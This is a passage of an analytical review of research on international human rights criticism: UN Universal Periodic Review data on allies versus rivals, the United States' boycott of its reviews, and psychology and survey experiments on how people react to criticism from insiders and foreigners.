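States tend to raise safe subjects with friends and politically sensitive ones with rivals, which may explain part of the gap in acceptance. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* found this tendency in UPR data. It also found that the pattern varies greatly by issue. On some violations, states are more likely to criticize their geopolitical partners than to criticize other countries, which challenges the usual view that states condemn adversaries and go easy on friends whatever the violation.

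A government can show concern for human rights without losing a friend by raising a safe issue, while one that wants to hurt an adversary will raise whatever is most damaging for the regime to discuss. Terman and Voeten's controls remove only part of the resulting distortion, because demands within any of their eight broad subjects can still differ in sensitivity.

A simple calculation shows how much hidden difference it would take to explain the result. Suppose half of all demanding recommendations are sensitive and half are safe, and that targets accept 40 percent of the sensitive ones and 72 percent of the safe ones. The average is then 56 percent, which is the real figure for demanding recommendations. To produce the 8-point gap with no effect of identity, the friendlier critic would have to make 75 percent of its requests safe ones, against 50 percent for the other:

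(0.75 − 0.50) × (0.72 − 0.40) = 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08

That is a big difference between critics only one standard deviation apart. But if targets accepted 20 percent of sensitive requests and 92 percent of safe ones, a difference of 11 percentage points would be enough to produce the gap. Hidden differences in sensitivity could plausibly explain much of it, perhaps all.

The gap does survive when Terman and Voeten look only at the most demanding recommendations, so it can't come merely from friends sending more praise. It would be a mistake, though, to read the rise from 6 points to 8 as a sign that identity matters more when the stakes are higher. In the type of model they use, known as a logit, an effect of constant strength b changes the probability p by roughly

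b × p × (1 − p)

which is largest when p is near one half. Targets accept about 73 percent of all recommendations, judging by the rates at each level of severity, and 56 percent of the demanding ones. With b at 0.30, the effect is about 6 points in the first group and a little over 7 in the second. Nearly all of the increase could therefore come from the arithmetic.

Prearranged recommendations are another problem. A government that tells a friend in advance which requests it would welcome will naturally accept them, and some may describe things it already intended to do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list complicity between states over the wording of recommendations among the weaknesses of the UPR. Such coordination depends on friendship, but it isn't evidence that friends can persuade a government to do something it didn't want to do.

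A stricter test would compare recommendations with the same content, made to the same target at the same session. Critics often repeat one another, for example by asking for the same treaty to be ratified, so the records should contain many suitable cases. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because a government that accepts a friend's request to ratify a treaty and only notes a rival's request for the same treaty has still promised to do what the rival asked, while refusing it any credit.

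### From accepting to doing

The main evidence that states act more often on recommendations they accept is the UPR Info count cited earlier, which found action on 48 percent of accepted recommendations and 19 percent of noted ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also cite 48 percent from UPR Info, but as the average for all recommendations. If they are right, and the 19 percent comes from the same count, governments must have acted on about 59 percent of the recommendations they accepted, and the gap between accepted and noted recommendations is about 40 points rather than 29.

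Under either reading, friends obtain little extra action. A critic one standard deviation closer to the target can expect about 6 more acceptances for every 100 recommendations. If accepting a recommendation made a government 29 to 40 percentage points more likely to act on it, those 6 acceptances would lead to about 2 more actions. That estimate is probably too high, because acceptance probably doesn't cause all of the difference. It also leaves out anything an ally achieves after the review, for instance by raising its recommendation in private over the next four years.

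How often governments follow through also depends on the subject. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues followed 156 health recommendations to eight countries from the first round of reviews. After two and a half years, the countries had carried out 21 percent fully and 41 percent partly. UPR Info's broader figures were similar, with some action on 64 percent of recommendations about the right to health and 78 percent of those about HIV and AIDS. Contentious health subjects such as safe abortion rarely came up, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find unsurprising in a review by peers.

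If allies prefer safe subjects, governments will carry out their recommendations more often simply because those recommendations are easier. None of these counts separates allies' recommendations from rivals', so they cannot show whether a government is more likely to do what it agreed to when the request came from an ally. A study would have to track accepted recommendations of similar difficulty from both allies and rivals. It would also need a strict definition of success, because a country can partly carry out a vague request with little effort, and allies seem to make more vague requests.

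### When no single state is the critic

The speaker's identity matters less in other review bodies. Leiden University's *When recommendations collide* contrasts the UPR with the ten UN treaty bodies, most of which are committees of independent experts that question governments about a particular treaty and then issue recommendations. Because the recommendations come from the whole committee, a state under review can't accept an ally's points and dismiss a rival's. Nationality still has some influence, since members of the Committee against Torture tended to use a milder style with their home countries' trade partners. But it is harder for a government to blame the criticism on a hostile power.

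People who know both systems tend to credit the treaty bodies with describing each country accurately and helping governments learn, and the UPR with putting governments under pressure from their peers and the public. This is roughly what we would expect if pressure comes from relationships between states, because the experts on treaty bodies have no arms or aid to withhold. Another possible explanation is that ministers and journalists follow the UPR more closely.

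Peer review can also be collective. Since 1999, a working group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has reviewed how states enforce a convention against bribing foreign officials. It examines whether states have the right laws and whether prosecutors pursue cases, and scholars of peer review regard it highly. As in the UPR, the critics are governments, but they review a single subject and reach their conclusions as a group. A state that rejects those conclusions defies the whole group, so it has a harder time presenting its defiance as standing up to a rival. The group's narrow subject and similar members might explain its reputation just as well.

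### The United States stays away

All of this research assumes that the state under review takes part. The United States voted against creating the Human Rights Council but took part in the UPR for years, even after President Trump withdrew it from the Council during his first term. According to *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*, published by the conservative advocacy group C-Fam, Washington stopped contributing to other countries' reviews on the day of Trump's second inauguration in 2025 and submitted no national report for its own.

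The United States sent no delegation to its review, scheduled for November 7, 2025. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025), the government had announced the boycott in August. The Council urged it to resume cooperation and rescheduled the review for November 2026. Cuba's representative said the United States was "afraid of the result of this exercise", TRT World reported. Only Israel had missed a review before, in early 2013, and its postponed review took place ten months later.

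The United States did not follow Israel's example, and its seat was empty again on November 10, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called this unprecedented in the nearly 20-year history of the process. The Council's president presented a draft decision again asking the United States to resume cooperation, according to TAG24's *US human rights advocates demand accountability as Trump administration skips UN review* (2026).

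Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) says the Council postponed the review until January 2027, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026) says it postponed only its discussion of how to respond. EconoTimes, citing the American broadcaster NPR, adds that rights groups are looking for another way to put their allegations on record and that some people worry other countries will copy the United States.

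The boycott is a form of defiance that a count of accepted recommendations misses. Because the United States has avoided answering both its allies and its rivals, its behavior can't show whether it would have treated them differently. The theory predicts that it would at least be reluctant to disappoint its allies, but most of them depend on it for security more than it depends on them, and skipping a review in Geneva may not seem to put any of those relationships at risk.

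American silence about other countries may matter more for future research. The United States is an ally or arms supplier to dozens of states, and since January 2025 they have received no UPR recommendations from it. In the same year, its votes in the General Assembly moved away from those of its main allies, which changed the most common measure of closeness between states. If American allies now accept a smaller share of the demanding recommendations they receive, the reason may be that the friend with the most leverage over them no longer makes any, not that they have become more defiant.

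## How people take criticism from inside and outside their group

Friendly and hostile governments ask for different things in UN reviews, but psychologists can show everyone the same criticism and change only the speaker's group. People usually resist the same criticism more when it comes from an outsider, a pattern known as the intergroup sensitivity effect.

### The same words from a different speaker

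Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians scripts of positive or negative comments about Australia. They told some participants that the speaker was Australian and others that the speaker came from another country. Participants tolerated criticism from a fellow Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. University students reacted the same way to criticism of students. People welcomed praise equally from insiders and outsiders, as Adelman and Verkuyten (2019) note in *Rules of engagement*, so they do not simply dislike hearing foreigners talk about their country.

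Listeners' reactions to criticism seem to depend more on why they think the critic spoke than on how much the critic knows about their country. Foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met just as much defensiveness as those who had never visited, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004). Participants in the original experiments saw insiders' criticism as more legitimate and constructive. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) found that such judgments about motive help explain the effect.

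Critics can make listeners more or less receptive by changing what those listeners believe about their motives. Tan (2016), in *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, reviews experiments in which insiders lost their advantage because they were new to the group or seemed weakly attached to it. Outsiders did better when they said "we" instead of "they", or admitted that their own group had the same problem. Tan also found the effect between groups that meant nothing outside the laboratory, whose members had supposedly overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen.

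This resembles Terman's argument about credibility, but the reasoning is cruder. Participants in these experiments infer a critic's good or bad intentions from the critic's group membership alone, even when the critic loses nothing by speaking.

Participants also give up nothing when they make ratings, so Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, tested whether people would sacrifice something to answer an outsider. They had 118 University of Wyoming students read a comment about the lack of culture and diversity among students there. Half believed a fellow student had written it, and half believed the writer attended Colorado State University, a nearby rival. The students then had five minutes to write a reply and solve as many anagrams as they could. Those answering the rival student wrote for an average of 129 seconds and solved 3.7 anagrams, while the others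 wrote for 90 seconds and solved 5.2. Those answering the rival disagreed with the comment no more than the others did, but 21 percent of them criticized the commenter, compared with 3 percent of the others.

In a later experiment, students earned a ticket in a draw for a $30 gift card for each anagram they solved, and the source of the comment no longer clearly affected how long they spent replying. Even a small incentive may weaken the urge to answer back.

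### Canada, China and Japan

Almost all of this work took place in Australia, Europe and the United States. Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, repeated it with 2,207 adults: 666 in Canada, 786 in China and 755 in Japan. Before collecting data in March 2023, they registered their predictions and had outside reviewers approve the plan.

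Participants believed they were rating comments that earlier volunteers had made about international teamwork. Each read four comments of just over 60 words, all describing people from some country as difficult to work with. Two were about the participant's own country and two were about another country. In each pair, one comment was attributed to someone from the criticized country and the other to a foreigner. A Canadian might read a Chinese person's complaint about Canadians and a Japanese person's complaint about the Chinese. Software matched comments to speakers at random, so no speaker systematically got the harsher text.

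After each comment, participants rated how constructive and how threatening it was, what they thought of the commenter, and how angry they felt. They then gave the commenter between 0 and 12 tickets in a lottery for a bonus worth about $50. Participants themselves received five tickets plus half the number they awarded. Someone who punished a critic by awarding none therefore got six fewer tickets than someone who awarded all 12, and had a lower chance of winning.

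The table shows how much worse outsiders fared than insiders, using a standard measure called *d*. Here, *d* is the average gap between a participant's responses to the two speakers, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. A *d* of zero would mean the speaker made no difference on average.

| Response | Own country criticized: Canada | China | Japan | Another country criticized: Canada | China | Japan |
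|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less constructive | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| More threatening | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Lower opinion of commenter | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |
| More anger | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.28 |
| Fewer lottery tickets | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.20 |

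When the comments were about their own country, participants in all three countries treated the foreigner worse than the compatriot on every measure, but the effects were small. If the gaps followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.28 for lottery tickets would mean that about 61 percent of Chinese participants gave the foreigner fewer tickets than the compatriot. The share would be 57 percent in Canada and 54 percent in Japan, compared with 50 percent for an even split. These figures are rough because participants chose from a few fixed amounts, and some must have given both speakers the same number.

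Participants' anger also depended much more on which country was criticized than on who was speaking. Whether a comment was about their own country or another one explained about 9 percent of the variation in anger, compared with about 1 percent for whether the speaker was an insider or an outsider.

Chinese participants reacted more strongly than Canadians or Japanese to foreign criticism of their own country on all five measures. A programming error showed them cents instead of tickets for the first three comments, but their decisions on the fourth, which displayed correctly, followed the same pattern. A bigger worry is that the people who finished may not be typical. Partly because people failed attention checks, 56 percent of Chinese entries were incomplete, compared with 35 percent of Canadian ones.

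Thürmer and colleagues chose China to represent collectivist cultures, in which people put more weight on defending the group. But participants' own collectivism scores did not predict how they responded to criticism. Only "vertical individualism", a taste for competing for one's own place in a hierarchy, consistently did, and people who scored higher on it were harder on foreigners who criticized their country. Collectivism is therefore a doubtful explanation for the Chinese result. Another possible explanation is international politics. Chinese participants heard criticism from Canadians and Japanese, whose governments both had strained relations with Beijing, while Canadian and Japanese participants each heard it from people from one friendly and one unfriendly country.

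### Defending one's own group or enforcing a rule

Psychologists disagree about why people take criticism worse from outsiders. One view, in line with social identity theory, is that people are protecting their own group. If so, the effect should be strongest among those who identify most with the group, and should disappear when the criticism is of another group. The other view is that people follow a social rule that you may criticize your own group but not other people's. In that case, bystanders from neither group should also object to outside critics.

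Bystanders who don't belong to the criticized group also often respond more negatively to criticism from outsiders than from insiders. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, expected that a social rule might affect what people said, but that only committed members of the criticized group would pay to punish an outsider. Instead, bystanders showed a larger effect than members did, in both their behavior and their ratings. McCrea, Erion and Thürmer (2021), in *Why punish critical outgroup commenters?*, found the same in an experiment with more than 800 people. Participants punished outside critics even when the critics would never learn of it, which looks more like retribution than an attempt to change how the critics behave.

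Adelman and Verkuyten tested the two explanations on the reception of refugees, an issue that was already dividing the Netherlands. In their first study, 808 ethnic Dutch participants read about a man who had put up a poster in Gouda. The poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for problems with refugee reception. The man, who had grown up and worked in the Netherlands, was called either Johan Kok, a typically Dutch name, or Yusuf Hamdi, a Middle Eastern one.

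Participants agreed more with each man, and were more willing to let him display his poster, when it criticized his own group. On a seven-point scale of agreement, Kok scored 3.75 when he blamed the Dutch and 2.96 when he blamed refugees. Hamdi scored 3.21 when he blamed refugees and 2.92 when he blamed the Dutch. If participants had mainly favored their own group, they should have preferred Kok whatever his poster said.

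A second study, with 404 people, produced weaker results in the same direction. Hamdi's name might not have been enough to make him seem like a refugee, so the third study, with 369 people, described him as a former refugee. The preference for internal critics was stronger again in that study. How strongly participants felt Dutch made no meaningful difference in any of the studies.

In the second and third studies, participants also thought internal critics were more constructive and better informed. These two judgments statistically accounted for the difference in agreement, but that doesn't prove the judgments caused it, because people may decide that someone is well informed after finding that they agree with him. Participants also showed some favoritism. In the first study, they were far more accepting of Kok than of Hamdi when each blamed the Dutch, and their preference for internal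 critics was weaker when refugees were the target. Adelman and Verkuyten conclude that people may be applying the rule and protecting their group at the same time.

The comparison of three countries also supports a mixed explanation. Canadians and Japanese penalized outside critics at least as heavily when the target was another country as when it was their own, which the rule would predict. Chinese bystanders thought outside criticism somewhat less constructive and more threatening, but they were no angrier at the outsider and withheld no more tickets, which fits the idea that they were mainly defending China. However, national identification did not significantly change the effect in the sample as a whole. Some of the reactions seemed to fade among people who barely identified with their country, but the evidence was inconclusive.

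The best evidence for group defense comes from the later Wyoming experiments. When students first affirmed their group's virtues in an unrelated area, they no longer neglected their own work to argue with the outsider. If they had only been enforcing a rule about who may criticize, praising their group should have made little difference.

The cause matters for shaming between states because other countries are often watching. If people everywhere apply the rule, a foreign critic may lose sympathy among onlookers as well as in the target country, and will find it harder to embarrass the target in front of them. But an audience can also make people more receptive to criticism. *Who says we are bad people?* (Rabinovich and Morton, 2010) found that outsiders were more effective when they blamed a group's character than when they blamed its circumstances, but only if other outsiders would see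 how the group responded. Concern for the group's image explained the result. Snyder would expect attacks on character to provoke anger, so this finding counts against his theory, at least where the target cares what onlookers think.

### When criticism from one's own side hurts more

Some experiments seem to contradict the intergroup sensitivity effect. In the two studies in *Falling on deaf ears* (2022), with 194 and 49 participants, people received evaluations of their character from members of their group and from outsiders. They said negative evaluations from their own group affected them more. Brain recordings in the second study also showed that they gave more attention to feedback from their own group at an early stage of processing.

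Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2024), in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, suggest that the findings conflict because they come from different situations. People who are being judged feel rejection by their own group more strongly because they care more about its opinion. In most research on intergroup sensitivity, people instead assess with some detachment whether a comment is fair or constructive, and they judge outsiders more harshly.

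This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by measuring both reactions to the same criticism. Feeling and judgment are also hard to separate, since foreigners' comments made participants in Canada, China and Japan angrier as well as more dismissive. It may be more accurate to say that people are hurt by criticism from insiders and annoyed by criticism from outsiders. Similarly, a government might care more about an ally's disapproval and yield to it for that reason.

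Rösler and colleagues also tried to make outside criticism easier to accept. They gave participants negative feedback on selfish decisions about donating to charity, and some senders said they wanted to help. In a first study of 44 people, when senders gave no reason for their feedback, participants rated outsiders' intentions about 0.7 points worse than insiders' on a seven-point scale. The gap nearly vanished when senders said they wanted to help. Participants also thought the feedback slightly less unfair in that case, but in a second study the difference was only about a tenth of a point. A rival government would probably gain even less by professing good intentions, because the target has more reason to doubt it.

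### From individuals to governments

These experiments compare insiders with outsiders, and any foreign government is an outsider. On its own, the intergroup sensitivity effect predicts that people will resist criticism from allies and rivals alike. An ally could have an advantage if people see it as part of a larger "we", such as a group of democracies, or assume that it means well. Both ideas fit the research on motives, but the experiments don't test them. The Wyoming study, for instance, included a rival university but no friendly one for comparison.

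In experiments that Tan reviews, people became less tolerant of critics from their own group when they were thinking about conflict with another group, or when the critic spoke in front of a public audience. Domestic critics of a government could therefore lose some of their natural advantage during a dispute with a rival, when people are also least likely to listen to foreign critics.

The participants were also private individuals, and no one asked them to change a policy. They judged short comments by other private individuals about what people from the participants' own country are like. Survey experiments that name governments as the critics more closely resemble shaming between states.

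Thürmer and colleagues may already have some of the data needed to compare friendly and unfriendly critics. Their software randomly assigned each critic's foreign country, so about half of the Canadians should have read a complaint about Canada from a Japanese person and half from a Chinese person. The main analysis combines the two, but the data are public. If Canadians were just as hard on the Japanese critic as on the Chinese one, the effect would have more to do with the critic being foreign than with the critic being a rival.

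## Survey experiments on foreign criticism in the criticized country

Some survey experiments on foreign criticism randomly vary only the critic, so researchers can tell whether the critic's identity matters. Others compare people who are shown a criticism with people who are shown nothing. Researchers can then tell whether that criticism changes opinion, but not whether it would have had a different effect coming from another critic.

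Only experiments that vary who delivers the criticism can directly test the claim that targets listen to allies and resist rivals. Researchers have run such experiments in Israel, China and the United States, but none of the three compared a named ally with a named rival.

### An ally's citizens criticize Israel

Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2024), in *Whose critique matters?*, compared reactions to criticism from an Israeli, a Jewish American and a non-Jewish American. According to UC Merced's *Study Examined How Jewish Israelis React to Human Rights Criticism* (2024), more than 2,000 Jewish Israelis took part in the fall of 2021 and read a short statement that held Israel responsible for the "dismal condition of the Palestinians" and called on it to act. The critic addressed either an Israeli or an international audience.

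Respondents agreed more with Israeli critics than with American ones and thought better of them. Criticism from Americans, Jewish or not, made respondents less supportive of improving Israel's human rights practices, while criticism from an Israeli did not. Respondents thought Jewish Americans meant better than other Americans did, but otherwise responded no more favorably to them. Israeli critics seemed less constructive when they spoke to an audience abroad, but the audience otherwise made no difference.

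American criticism backfired even though the United States is Israel's most important ally, as the intergroup sensitivity effect would predict. This counts against the simple claim that people accept criticism from a friendly country. But the Americans in the experiment were private individuals who couldn't withdraw weapons or diplomatic support. Abramson and colleagues also didn't include a critic from a hostile country. If an Iranian had made the same statement, the backlash might have been much larger, in which case the Americans would have had an advantage over a hostile critic.

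Abramson and Menon ran two more experiments in Israel during the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. According to UCLA, one tested petitions by Jewish Americans to the Israeli government or to the Biden administration. The other tested criticism from two Jewish American organizations, the center-right AIPAC and the center-left J Street. The criticism generally neither increased support for changing how Israel was fighting nor caused a backlash. However, J Street persuaded some respondents to support condemning violence by Israeli settlers, which was perhaps the policy that required the least sacrifice. Criticism of Israel by Jewish Americans therefore does not always cause the backlash seen earlier.

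### The United States and the African Union criticize China

Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. Some read that a spokeswoman for either the United States or the African Union (AU), which Beijing treats as friendly, had criticized the state of women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. A control group read nothing. Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights because Chinese people discuss the subject fairly openly, and researchers in China cannot run surveys on more sensitive human rights.

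The American criticism made respondents about 6.6 percentage points less likely to say that women's rights in China were not good enough, and about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. The AU's criticism had no effect, and the gap between the two critics was statistically significant on the question about women's rights. The size of the American effect is uncertain, since the reported significance level implies a plausible range of roughly 1 to 12 points.

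This is good evidence that a rival can provoke a backlash with words that are harmless from someone else, but not that a friendlier critic persuades people, since the AU persuaded no one. In Gruffydd-Jones's 100 interviews that spring, many people believed the AU's concern was sincere but thought it hypocritical, because African countries had their own problems with gender equality. Perceived hypocrisy alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reaction to the United States.

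General dislike of Americans doesn't explain the reaction either. Respondents who liked the United States reacted more strongly, if anything, to its criticism. Distrust of Washington's policy toward China mattered more, and many interviewees said the United States made such comments to attack their country. Still, the United States and the AU differ in power and prominence as well as in their relations with Beijing. Criticism from a powerful country on good terms with China would have made a cleaner comparison.

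Gruffydd-Jones also tested whether people were defending the nation or the Communist Party. At the end of the survey, everyone who had read the criticism read a further sentence saying that the spokeswoman blamed the government and not the Chinese people. When they answered the question about women's rights again, the backlash had disappeared. This suggests that critics can reduce resentment by separating a government from its people, though Snyder doubts that audiences will accept the distinction. But because everyone who read the criticism also read the further sentence, the backlash might have faded by then without it.

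### Allies and non-allies criticize the United States

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz 2022) examines the promises countries make under the Paris Agreement to limit climate change, rather than human rights. The 2,878 Americans surveyed in January 2021 read about a future in which the United States had pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent but had passed laws that would cut them by only 5 percent.

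Some respondents read no criticism. Others read that many countries, many allies, many non-allies, or many allies and many non-allies had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. Respondents who read about only allies or only non-allies also read that no other countries had commented.

Criticism from "many countries" lowered approval of the government's conduct by 19 points, and the other three versions lowered it by 13 to 16. Tingley and Tomz concluded that the critic's identity made no systematic difference.

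However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. According to the *Appendix to "The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support"*, 389 people read criticism from allies alone and 385 read criticism from non-allies alone. With groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of 7 points. In the UN reviews, critics who were one standard deviation closer to the target had an advantage of about 6 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size, Tingley and Tomz would have needed about 1,100 people in each group.

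Criticism from non-allies moved opinion in the direction the critics wanted, with no sign of a backlash. But "non-allies" is a much broader category than rivals, and respondents may have pictured Switzerland or India rather than China or Russia. They also read about criticism from many countries at once, which is harder to dismiss as one government's hostility. An experiment that named China as the only critic might have produced a different result.

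### Who chooses to read criticism

In all these experiments, respondents read what the researchers gave them. In everyday life, people can skip a story about foreign criticism, and many never come across it. Researchers call the tendency to seek out some information and avoid the rest selective exposure. If people who would seek out criticism react differently from people who would avoid it, an ordinary survey experiment may give a misleading picture of how people react outside it.

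Gruffydd-Jones addressed this in the COVID-19 experiment mentioned earlier, conducted with 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021. Respondents first chose one of three headlines, which were about American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, the vaccination of foreign students in Guangzhou, and the declining appeal of monster movies. Gruffydd-Jones then randomly assigned each person to read either the story about the criticism or the one about movies, regardless of their choice. In the critical story, the American secretary of state accused China of concealing the epidemic and said it should be held responsible.

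Nationalists were more likely than other participants to avoid the criticism, although Gruffydd-Jones had predicted that they would seek it out. Among the 397 people who chose the criticism, 62 percent were more nationalist than average, compared with 74 percent of the other 766. There were good reasons to expect either result, since nationalists might find the criticism unpleasant to read, but some people enjoy getting angry at an opponent or want to prepare a reply.

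Reading the criticism raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 among people who had not chosen to read it. It also made them 3.2 points more likely to call China the best country in the world and 5.2 points more likely to call it democratic. Almost every effect was smaller than one point among people who had chosen to read it.

Everyone had already seen the critical headline, so these figures measure only the added effect of the full story. The total backlash may have been larger, and the headline may already have affected some of the people who wanted to read more.

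Suppose, for simplicity, that the backlash is 4 points among those who wouldn't choose the story and zero among those who would. If state television shows it to everyone, average support for the government rises by

(766 / 1,163) × 4 + (397 / 1,163) × 0 ≈ 2.6 points

Support doesn't change if only the people who want to read the story see it. A standard survey experiment would show a 2.6-point rise in either case. Even this calculation probably overstates how many people would find the story on their own, since few real readers choose from a list of three headlines.

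All the criticism came from the United States, so the experiment can't show how much of the backlash was due to rivalry. In the 2016 women's rights experiment, American criticism made people more satisfied with the conditions it condemned, but in 2021 it barely changed their opinion of how the government had handled COVID-19. Gruffydd-Jones suggests this is because people had already made up their minds after living through more than a year of the pandemic.

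### Why the backlash came with support for an inquiry

The people who rallied to the Chinese government also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries by Chinese media, a civil body in China and the United Nations into how the authorities had first handled COVID-19. Gruffydd-Jones had intended to count this support as a sign of compliance, so the same people seemed to become both more supportive of their government and more willing to comply with its critic.

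One explanation is that the story made respondents more worried about the virus and more eager to know how the outbreak began. Their support for an inquiry into the American response also rose, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, they may have wanted an inquiry to prove China innocent. The increase appeared among more nationalist respondents and those with more negative views of the United States, who had the most reason to want China cleared.

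However, Gruffydd-Jones also divided respondents by whether they would want to read the criticism at any point, not just first, and both groups became more supportive of inquiries. That fits general concern about the virus somewhat better than hurt national pride. The researchers could have asked what respondents expected an inquiry to find. Without that information, support for an inquiry is poor evidence of compliance, because someone could disagree with the American secretary of state and still want an inquiry in the hope that the UN would clear China's name.

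### When criticism works as intended

Tingley and Tomz first tested foreign criticism over the Paris Agreement in the fall of 2018, with 2,884 Americans. They varied how much an imagined government did to meet its pledge and whether many countries criticized that government. The table shows the share of respondents who approved of the government's conduct.

| What the US government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
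|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

The criticism made a big difference to public approval only when the government had partly kept its promise with a 5 percent cut, which could look like either progress or a broken promise. Few people approved of a government that did nothing, even when no one criticized it, and most still supported one that had kept its promise, even when it was criticized.

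Criticism therefore gave the government a stronger incentive to make larger cuts. Without criticism, going from a 5 percent cut to the promised 25 percent would raise approval by only 9 points. If other countries criticized the United States only when it fell short, keeping the promise would raise approval by about 30 points.

Part of this effect may come from what respondents learned rather than from shame or the critics being foreign. The critics told respondents that the small cut violated a promise, which some might not have realized on their own. An American newspaper that pointed this out might have lowered approval just as much.

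The government lost 22 points when it was criticized and did not reply, but only 8 when it apologized and promised to do more. When it told other countries not to meddle, it still lost 16 points on average. This defiance reduced the loss from 14 points to 4 among Republicans and from 24 to 9 among Independents, but Democrats reacted even more negatively than to the criticism alone.

This supports part of the argument that leaders can win support at home by standing up to foreigners. A president who depends on Republican voters could use defiance to limit the damage from foreign criticism. But even among Republicans, the government was no more popular than it would have been without the criticism, so the experiment gives leaders no reason to provoke it.

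Koliev, Page and Tallberg (2022), in *The Domestic Impact of International Shaming*, found that criticism also had substantial effects in Sweden on public opinion about government policy on human rights and climate change. The effect was larger for human rights. Criticism affected people whether or not they supported the governing parties. The government's replies seemed to weaken the effect of criticism over climate change but not over human rights.

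### Critic, issue or country?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why criticism worked in some of them and backfired in others.

| Country surveyed | Critic | Issue | How opinion moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel (Abramson and colleagues) | Israelis, Jewish Americans or other Americans | Treatment of Palestinians | Backlash against both kinds of American |
| China (Gruffydd-Jones, 2016 survey) | United States or AU | Women's rights | Backlash against the United States only |
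| China (Gruffydd-Jones, 2021 survey) | United States | COVID-19 | Backlash among people who had not chosen the story |
| United States (Tingley and Tomz) | Many countries, including allies or non-allies | Climate change | Toward the critics |
| Sweden (Koliev and colleagues) | International critics | Human rights and climate change | Toward the critics |

Criticism over human rights worked better than criticism over climate change in Sweden, so the subject of the criticism alone can't explain the pattern. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that the response depends on whether a government has turned the issue into a test of national pride, as China and Israel have with human rights.

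Rivalry alone can't explain the backlash either, because American criticism backfired in Israel as well as in China. The critic's identity seems to matter within each country, since Israelis responded better to criticism from Israelis than from Americans, and Chinese respondents reacted worse to criticism from the United States than from the AU.

An experiment in four other countries shows that people may reject an accusation from a source they distrust even when their own country is not the target. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Some read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, and others read that the International Criminal Court had. The American accusation made respondents less likely to believe Russia was guilty and less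 supportive of sanctions. The court's accusation persuaded some groups, but its average effects were often too small to distinguish from chance.

These respondents had no national honor to defend, so wounded pride cannot be the only source of a backlash. The American accusation also made them trust the United States less as a source of information. When a government that people distrust makes an accusation, it may therefore make its next one even less convincing.

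The effects of criticism could differ between countries because their people hold different attitudes. In Sweden, criticism worked best on people who already supported human rights, climate action and international cooperation. In the Chinese women's rights experiment, the backlash was stronger among people with more national pride. Criticism may therefore backfire on average in a country with many committed nationalists, even if each type of person reacts as they would elsewhere.

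But foreign criticism doesn't always push nationalists further from what the critic wants. *Does Foreign Climate Shaming Lead to Nationalist Backlash?*, published in New Security Beat, describes two survey experiments that Matias Spektor and colleagues ran in Brazil. Strong nationalists were less likely than other Brazilians to express regret when foreigners criticized Brazil over climate change. The great majority rejected the criticism, often because they suspected the critic's motives, but did not want Brazil to double down on the behavior. Researchers who asked only whether people resented the critic would have overestimated defiance.

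The American results also vary over time. Criticism reduced Republicans' approval of the 5 percent cut by 15 points in 2018 but had no effect on them in the January 2021 experiment, whether it came from allies or from others. Tingley and Tomz have no explanation for the change, but it shows that one survey's results may not hold in the same country later.

The form of the criticism may also matter. Americans judged whether an imaginary future government had kept a specific promise, while Chinese and Israeli respondents read broader complaints about their real countries. Tingley and Tomz cite research that finds little difference between reactions to hypothetical and real scenarios, but people may still find it easier to criticize an unnamed future administration than their own country today.

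The most plausible reading is that national politics and people's attachment to their country largely determine whether foreign criticism persuades or offends them, and that the critic's identity makes either reaction more or less likely. Researchers could test this by showing people in several countries the same criticism, attributed to an ally, a neutral state or a rival. They would need to include one issue that the government has tied to national pride and one that it has not.

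### From public opinion to government conduct

A change in public opinion affects policy only if the government responds to it, which can happen in authoritarian states as well as democracies. Gruffydd-Jones cites research that attributes China's reduced use of the death penalty largely to public anger over wrongful executions, such as that of Nie Shubin, who was executed ten years before another man confessed to the killing. Protests against COVID-19 lockdowns were also a major reason the government later lifted them. But neither example shows that foreign criticism produced the public pressure.

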